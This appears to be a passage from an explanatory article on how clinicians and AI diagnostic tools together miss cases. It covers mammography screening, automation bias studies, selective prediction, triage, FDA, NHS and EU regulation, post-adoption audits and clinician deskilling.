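In 93 cancer cases, the panel overruled a correct recall by the machine. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screen, 28 between screens and 52 at the next screen. The researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 cases. The machine had marked only the tumour in 24, the tumour and other areas in 20, and one of several tumours in 4. In the other 36 it had marked the wrong place, so the panel had no good reason to agree, and a recall might not have found the cancer.

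Earlier images probably also contributed. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the machine. The program doesn't use earlier images, so a panel that saw no change since the last screen had a reason to discount its result. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 considered the program unreliable for women with earlier images, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. This may partly reflect a general distrust of algorithms. Roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found such distrust, according to the JAMA essay described by Medical Economics.

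The panels also rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 machine false alarms that reached them, or about 25 for every correct recall they overruled. If a recall helps only when the machine has marked a tumour, they rejected about 48 false alarms for every helpful recall they overruled. So the panels did more good than harm unless a delayed diagnosis is worse than 25 to 48 false alarms, a range within the spread of published estimates of how the two harms compare. Their task was hard, since only about 1 in 15 of the cases they judged involved cancer.

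#### Ways to save the correct flags

Warren and colleagues suggest that the program should use earlier images, mark fewer wrong areas, and show how confident it is and what kind of abnormality it has found. Readers could also learn afterwards which of the machine's flags were right. The study tested none of these changes.

Another option is to let the machine's most confident recalls bypass arbitration. In simulations with Australian mammograms, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found that using a machine as a second reader, or as a filter for cases where it is highly confident, would improve sensitivity by 1.9–2.5% and specificity by up to 0.6%. A simulation can't show how readers would respond to such a filter, although this one tested several assumptions about automation bias.

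A hospital could also give the woman a better test instead of asking more people to look at the same image. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation from 2020 in which women with very high machine scores had further imaging, such as MRI, after two radiologists had cleared them. The machine picked out a substantial share of the women who later had interval cancers or cancers found at the next screen. MRI can show a tumour that a panel would have dismissed on a mammogram, but it is expensive and also causes false alarms.

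### Following wrong reassurance

A clinician can also miss a case through automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that this bias includes failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as well as following wrong advice.

The effect can be very large in experiments. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. These were errors in grading suspicion on a standard scale, and some wrong suggestions may have been too high rather than too low, so the figures are not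 rates of missed cancer. A program that is wrong in 30% of cases would also lose radiologists' trust fairly quickly in practice.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong AI advice, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

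Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90% of cases in the error-free group and 76% in the other. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

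Zwaan and colleagues replied that the trial shows the effect of misinformation, not automation bias. The design gives this objection some support, because the trial had no group of doctors working alone and so can't show which cases they would have got right without advice. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so some of the 14-point gap could reflect help from that advice rather than harm from the errors. The distinction affects the remedy. If doctors were simply misinformed, the model has to become more accurate, but if they abandoned correct judgements of their own, changing how they use it could help.

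#### Training, explanations and order

The doctors still made errors after the 20-hour course. The course may have helped, but Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group to compare them with.

Explanations of a model's predictions have also been disappointing. In an experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased model were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

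A third remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own judgement before seeing the machine's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors who saw a model's suggestion before forming an opinion deferred to it more, especially if it came with an explanation. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the machine's assessment first did at least as well as those who saw it second. Deference helps when the machine is right but does harm when it is wrong, so the best order depends on how often each happens.

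Telling clinicians to be more sceptical of the machine is therefore a risky way to treat automation bias. In the running example, at a correlation of 0.5, the machine and the clinicians disagree on 14 sick patients, and the machine is right on 12 of them. Clinicians would miss 10 patients if they always followed the machine and 20 if they never did. A warning to be more sceptical would probably increase missed cases, although it would also reduce false alarms. Where clinicians are better than the machine at finding the disease, the same warning would prevent misses.

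### Misreading silence

If wrong advice does harm, a tool could withhold the advice most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that when the tool withholds advice, clinicians decide as they would without it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. The clinicians made a separate treatment decision for each condition. At least four doctors had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right answers.

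Every clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with a machine that scored the likelihood of each condition. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the machine withheld the doubtful ones and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known answers to choose which predictions to withhold, so that they could separate the effect of abstaining from the difficulty of choosing when to abstain. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

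The results for the conditions with doubtful predictions were:

| | Unaided | Wrong advice shown | Machine abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice increased both false positives and false negatives. Because this experiment had an unaided baseline, it is better evidence of automation bias than the trial in Pakistan. When the machine abstained, false positives returned to the unaided level, but clinicians left as many conditions untreated as they had with wrong advice. A simulation would have predicted a false negative rate of 31%, but the actual rate was 11 percentage points higher. Judged by accuracy alone, abstaining would have looked like a partial success. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may do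 more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

Clinicians may have assumed that a condition was absent if the machine gave no score for it. Or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily, so that a high score for pneumonia seemed enough to explain a patient's illness. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the unaided cases always came first, but it would not obviously raise false negatives while leaving false positives unchanged.

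To try to prevent the first misunderstanding, the researchers required clinicians in the abstaining group to select a statement before continuing. It said that the machine might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. This check did not keep their false negative rate at the unaided level.

Familiarity with such tools might work better. Clinicians who had used decision support before had a false negative rate 2 percentage points higher when the machine abstained than when they worked unaided, compared with 13 points higher for those who had not. But the experienced group had only 78 people, who were older and more often doctors rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to test the difference. Jabbour and colleagues recommend formal training, which nobody has tested for this problem.

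Tools that give alerts give none for most patients, and clinicians can wrongly take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. A nurse can assume a patient doesn't have sepsis because no alarm has sounded, and a radiologist can look less carefully where a program has made no mark, as may have happened with the older mammography programs.

### Cases that no clinician sees

In rule-out triage, the machine clears the patients with the lowest scores and no clinician examines them, so no clinician can overrule the machine or follow it blindly. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, includes rule-out triage in a broader category in which the machine determines how many people, if any, read each examination.

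Rule-out triage works like the rule that both parties must flag a patient, since it detects the disease only if the machine passes the case on and the clinician then spots it. At the machine's ordinary threshold in the running example, triage would miss 22 to 28 patients, so programmes need a much lower threshold. Suppose the machine clears 6,000 of the 10,000 patients, including 1 who is sick. If clinicians do as well as before with the other 4,000, triage misses at most 21 patients, compared with 20 for clinicians alone, and clinicians see 60% fewer patients. The disease is also two and a half times as common among the patients they still see. Radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers when cancer was common, so triage could even reduce the total number of missed cases.

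Most of the evidence comes from replaying old examinations. In the 2020 Swedish simulation of 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without, the machine could clear many women without missing any cancer that the radiologists had found. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be 0.5% or somewhat more. *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* cites another simulation in which triage removed about 70% of examinations from human reading and sensitivity was 25% higher than with two human readers. But the triage used three-dimensional images and the human readers had ordinary mammograms, so the better images may explain much of the gain.

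A machine could remove a large share of examinations. In a US study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a program classed 58% of ordinary mammograms and 68% of three-dimensional ones as low risk.

The few cancers in examinations with low scores may be unusually dangerous. Lehnen and colleagues list the score, from 1 to 10, of every cancer that their program missed. If the screening unit had cleared all examinations with scores of 7 or below, it would have missed only 4 of the 115 cancers, but three of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. The radiologists found all three. Three cancers are too few to establish a pattern, and the larger MASAI trial found no sign of one. However, a false negative rate that counts every cancer equally would not show such a pattern.

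The best-tested safeguard is to keep one human reader for low-scoring examinations, as the MASAI trial did without a significant rise in interval cancers. This saves less work than removing the reader, but the reader may catch cancers the machine misses, as radiologists did in some cases in the German PRAIM study.

### The machine as a third reader

A screening programme can also keep both radiologists and add the machine. All three read every examination independently, and a panel discusses any examination that at least one of them flags. The radiologists give their own results before they see the machine's, so it can't falsely reassure them. Cancers that only one radiologist notices still reach the panel.

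Replacing one of two radiologists with a machine causes some cancers to be missed. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, before any arbitration, one reader and the machine flagged more cancers than two readers but missed 40 that the two readers had detected, 35 of them high risk. In a similar simulation with 122,969 Norwegian examinations, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* found that the detection rate would have fallen from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000.

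In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and a program independently read mammograms from 55,581 women. The three together led to the diagnosis of 269 cancers, according to AuntMinnie. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists without the program would have found 250, and one radiologist with the program 261. The program therefore added 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and the second radiologist added 8 that neither the program nor the first radiologist had flagged. The program alone would have found about 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, a result that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists as non-inferior.

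Lehnen and colleagues found a similar result with 15,356 women between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding the program raised the total to 115, an increase of 9.5% (confidence interval about 5% to 17%). An earlier study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), had one radiologist review the examinations that only the machine had flagged and found 7% more cancers.

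The extra reader makes more work for the panel. In the German unit, the number of examinations the panel discussed rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, fewer than patients and professionals accepted in the survey on bowel cancer scans. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the machine sent 1,345 additional examinations for review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, a rate of 4 false alarms per cancer. Each review usually took no longer than a routine reading. A higher threshold would have reduced the reviews to 896 and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

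The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. All nine invasive cancers that only the German program flagged were of a slow-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some may be overdiagnosed. A third reader also doesn't help a service that wants the machine to make up for a staff shortage, such as Britain's, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

It also does not stop people from overruling correct flags, since a panel still decides whom to recall. GEMINI's reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the machine's 1,345 flags, more than half of them after looking at earlier images. Earlier images were also a common reason for rejecting correct recalls in the London study. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to learn whether any of those the panel decided not to recall had cancer.

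## Approval, and counting misses after adoption

In the US, a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic software. Most radiology programs get it through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Because the company compares its program with an older product, it doesn't have to show that the program beats clinicians working alone, or that clinicians who use it miss fewer cases than the program would by itself.

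### What the FDA asks before sale

The evidence needed for approval depends on what the software does. Detection software marks suspicious areas for a clinician to check. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, but a clinician still reads every scan. The *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, written for manufacturers by the consultancy Innolitics, lists machine-only tests for both. Detection software also needs a reader study, because its marks influence the diagnosis. For triage software, the manufacturer instead measures how quickly the software notifies someone. The US regulation for triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, also calls for confidence intervals and separate results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

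BriefCase, a triage program, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. For its clearance, it was tested on 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed the condition. Its sensitivity was 94.2%, with an interval from 89.9% to 97.8%, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The program therefore missed about 8 patients, and its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The test can't show what would have happened to those 8 in a hospital. A radiologist would still have read their X-rays, but perhaps later than without the program, because flagged patients would have moved ahead of them.

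In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let manufacturers skip this review, under certain conditions, for several kinds of radiology software. RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, objected that prospective trials of such devices are still fairly rare and that the exemption would have covered entirely new products. The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. Carey reports that, for one type of detection software, every application the agency cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market, so earlier approval was a poor guide to the quality of the next test.

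The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program's performance changed. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition often becomes known only after a misdiagnosis. Even when a program flags a mammogram, radiologists may need a biopsy to find out whether the flag was right, and women with cleared mammograms rarely have one.

The FDA can also require a company to tell users what its product misses. In its approval order for SimpleScreen CRC, a test for bowel cancer, the FDA specifies a warning that the test detects only 57% of stage I cancers and misses 87% of advanced precancerous growths. The warning also states that 1 in 10 patients with a negative result may have a precancer. Patients can use this last figure directly because it applies to people who have received a negative result.

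### Software outside the device rules

Some decision support needs no FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart recordings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood result. It must offer recommendations without replacing the clinician's judgement. It must also let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

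The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and made a small correction to one issued three weeks earlier. Together they replaced guidance from 2022 that critics considered an obstacle to innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary. The FDA now says that it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples show where it draws the line:

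| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke |
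| Recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | Recommends a type of care for back pain after an injury |

Tools for urgent decisions stay under regulatory review because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning. This is sensible, but cases can also be missed in slower decisions. If a tool suggests one diagnosis and leaves out the right one, the clinician can check the reasoning behind the suggestion, but the tool gives none about the disease it left out. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests of language models were omissions of this kind.

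The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe how they tested it and in which patients it might perform badly. But developers don't have to submit a false negative rate to anyone before selling it.

The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are still open. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August that asks how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It had received hundreds of comments by November, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

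### Britain and the European Union

England's National Health Service has two safety standards for health software, in addition to the rules on medical devices. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered health professional who reviews the risks and signs off the system. A missed case goes into a hazard log, with ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm.

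The likelihood rating depends on whether it describes one patient or a whole hospital. In the running example, combined judgement misses 15 of 10,000 patients, so the chance for any one patient is 0.15%, but a hospital that assesses 10,000 patients a year should expect more than one miss a month. A safety officer could defend either "unlikely" or "almost certain", so the log is more useful if it also gives the rate and the number of patients.

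The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't adequately cover the risks of AI, and reports that focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after adoption. A public consultation closed on September 11, 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. In it, NHS England asked whether the accompanying guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should apply to medical devices. According to NHS guidance, the standards currently cover device software only if it is part of a wider health IT system.

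Health bodies currently have a legal duty to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent laws allow future versions to be binding on both health bodies and IT suppliers. For now, the NHS advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the current standards.

In the European Union, diagnostic software must be certified as a medical device, as the rheumatology model in the ALLIANCE trial was. The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate a system is, monitor it after sale, and design it so that the people overseeing it remain aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

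### What researchers have to report

Regulators and hospitals can judge a tool only if its studies report errors clearly. Checklists set out what researchers should include. Under STARD-AI (2025), which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, they should report confidence intervals and a full two-by-two table comparing the machine's results with those of the reference standard. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers small early studies in real clinics, they should list significant errors by the machine or its users, with their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on patients. They should also report how often users departed from the machine's advice, and why.

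Under CONSORT-AI (2020), reports of randomised trials should include an analysis of the machine's errors or explain why none was done. A trial can therefore comply without giving a false negative rate. All three standards concern how openly a study is reported, so a study of a dangerous tool could satisfy them.

### Rechecking cleared patients

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can audit for missed cases by giving a random sample of cleared patients the further test they would seldom get otherwise.

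Suppose 1 in 1,000 cleared patients is a missed case, roughly the rate for the machine alone in the running example. If the hospital rechecks 3,000 cleared patients, it should find about 3 misses. If the machine's sensitivity then falls from 90% to 80%, the miss rate doubles, and the hospital should find about 6 in the next audit of the same size. These counts are averages, so the hospital will still find 6 or more misses in about 8% of audits when the rate hasn't changed, and 3 or fewer in about 15% of audits when it has doubled.

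To keep false alerts below 5%, the hospital should investigate only if it finds 7 or more. It would then detect a doubling in only 39% of audits:

| Cleared patients rechecked | Misses expected normally | Misses expected after a doubling | Misses needed for an alert | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
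| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if the hospital already knows its normal miss rate. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 18,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the miss rate.

The recheck also has to be accurate. A second clinician who rereads 3,000 cleared scans with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% will find two or three misses and raise about 150 false alarms. All of those patients would need further tests to tell the misses from the false alarms.

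A hospital can find more misses with the same number of rechecks by concentrating on the cleared patients with the highest machine scores. If the top tenth contains half of the misses, 3,000 random rechecks in that group would find about 15, and the hospital would have a better than 90% chance of noticing if misses there doubled. However, a hospital that rechecked only this group would overlook a fault that made the machine give sick patients very low scores, so some of the rechecks have to be drawn at random from the other cleared patients.

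### Registries and flag rates

Linking records to a disease registry covers far more cleared patients than an audit can. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and has the same rate of interval cancers as the control group in the MASAI trial would have about 88 interval cancers among the women screened in a year. If half of those were misses, and misses then doubled, the total would rise to about 132, far more than chance would explain.

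The drawback is delay. With two years between screens, the programme would have screened another 100,000 women before it had the full count, and would have missed many more cancers at the higher rate. Registries are better suited to confirming a tool's long-term safety than to catching a sudden fault. For a condition like sepsis, which usually becomes apparent within days, missed cases can be counted from hospital records much sooner.

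Flag rates are available every day but contain little information about misses. In the running example, the machine flags 1,080 of 10,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 who are sick. If it began to miss 20 sick patients instead of 10, misses would double, but the number of flags would fall only to 1,070. The flag rate would drop from 10.8% to 10.7%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

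Tracking the flag rate helps detect a different fault, in which scores shift for everyone and the threshold no longer fits, as happened with Google's program in London. This takes almost no effort, so a hospital has good reason to do it while waiting for registry data. But a steady rate is not evidence that the machine is missing no more patients than before.

### When clinicians change their response

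Combined judgement can change even when the machine doesn't, because clinicians get used to the machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed this process in a US hospital system that introduced a program for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, about half of them taken after the program was introduced.

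Radiologists rejected almost 30% of the program's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that positive results were usually right, or started checking them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, and add that fear of liability could also have made radiologists reluctant to reject a positive result. Improvements to the program's interface over the same years may have contributed too.

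The study had no reference standard for most patients, so these rates measure disagreement, not error. In a hypothetical case where 85 of every 100 flags are correct, radiologists who reject 30 must be rejecting at least 15 real clots. Those who reject 12 might be rejecting none, so the change could have prevented many missed cases. But if only 70 of every 100 flags are correct, the 30 rejected flags could all be false alarms. Radiologists who reject only 12 would then be accepting at least 18 false alarms, and those patients might receive blood-thinning drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding.

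Radiologists could also miss clots when the program finds nothing. Overall, they diagnosed a clot in a steady 2–3% of the scans that the program had cleared. But the typical radiologist's rate fell sharply, while those who disagreed with the program most often became less willing to overrule it and then partly reverted. The steady average therefore hides changes in opposite directions. It would be worrying if many radiologists had stopped looking for clots that the program didn't flag, though they may have learned that its clearances were reliable.

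Radiologists split in the same way over positive results. The most sceptical rejected about 65% of them at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. So a patient's chance of having a correct flag overruled may depend heavily on who reads the scan.

Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologists or the program were right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the program had disagreed, both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot before the follow-up scan.

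The hospital's overall results don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the hospital adopted the program and 10.3% afterward, and death rates hardly changed. Only 1.7% of scans had rejected flags, so even a large change in how many of those flags were real clots would have had little effect on either rate.

The program was designed to move suspicious scans to the top of the queue, but in practice it worked mainly as a second opinion. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after he or she had already opened the scan. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* notes that companies mostly test triage tools without clinicians. Such tests can't predict how radiologists will respond to a second opinion, either at first or two years later.

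### Losing the ability to work unaided

Clinicians who use the machine may also become worse at finding disease on their own. This matters when the software fails, when a clinician moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, and whenever the clinician is supposed to catch the machine's misses.

The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without a detection program in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced one. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

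But loss of skill is only one possible cause. The study was not randomised, and the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with the program, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the program was off, which would be easier to reverse. The result is a good reason to test for loss of skill but doesn't show how common it is.

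### Trials of repeated use

Most trials are not designed to detect such changes. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of machine advice, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose measuring four effects, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. In this example, clinicians who have never used the machine miss 20 of 100 sick patients.

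| Effect | Comparison | Misses per 100 sick patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, against never using it | 13 against 20 | −7 |
| Habituation | Long use, against first use | 15 against 13 | +2 |
| Global | Long use, against never using it | 15 against 20 | −5 |
| Skilling | Machine removed after long use, against never using it | 23 against 20 | +3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial that reported only the fall from 20 to 15 would show that the machine was useful, but not that part of the benefit had already worn off or that clinicians would now do worse than before if the software stopped working. If a tool's benefit fades, the hospital might reduce unnecessary alerts or retrain its staff, whereas a tool that never helped may need replacing.

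Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring all four effects with a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign some clinicians to use the machine throughout and others never to use it. A third group starts using it at staggered times, and a fourth uses it from the start and stops at staggered times. At any moment, researchers can then compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it, all working in the same conditions. The Polish study had no group of doctors who never used the machine, so it had to compare doctors' performance with their own in earlier months.

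The design also avoids the contamination that can occur in trials that randomise patients, which can hide or exaggerate a machine's benefit. If clinicians' skills decline as they use the machine, their unaided decisions get worse and the machine looks better than it is. A simpler trial, in which each clinician either always or never uses the machine, can measure the global effect with fewer people but can't separate it into its parts.

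Wang and Baiocchi assume that the machine doesn't change during the trial and gives one recommendation for each decision. Language models often violate both assumptions. Such trials must also be very large to measure missed cases. To detect a rise in misses from 20% to 23% after the machine is removed, researchers would need about 2,900 sick patients in each of the two groups, before allowing for differences between clinicians. At a prevalence of 1%, that is about 290,000 patients per group, all of whom would have to see a clinician at the right stage of the trial. Loss of skill is easier to study in colonoscopy, where doctors find an adenoma in a quarter or more of patients.
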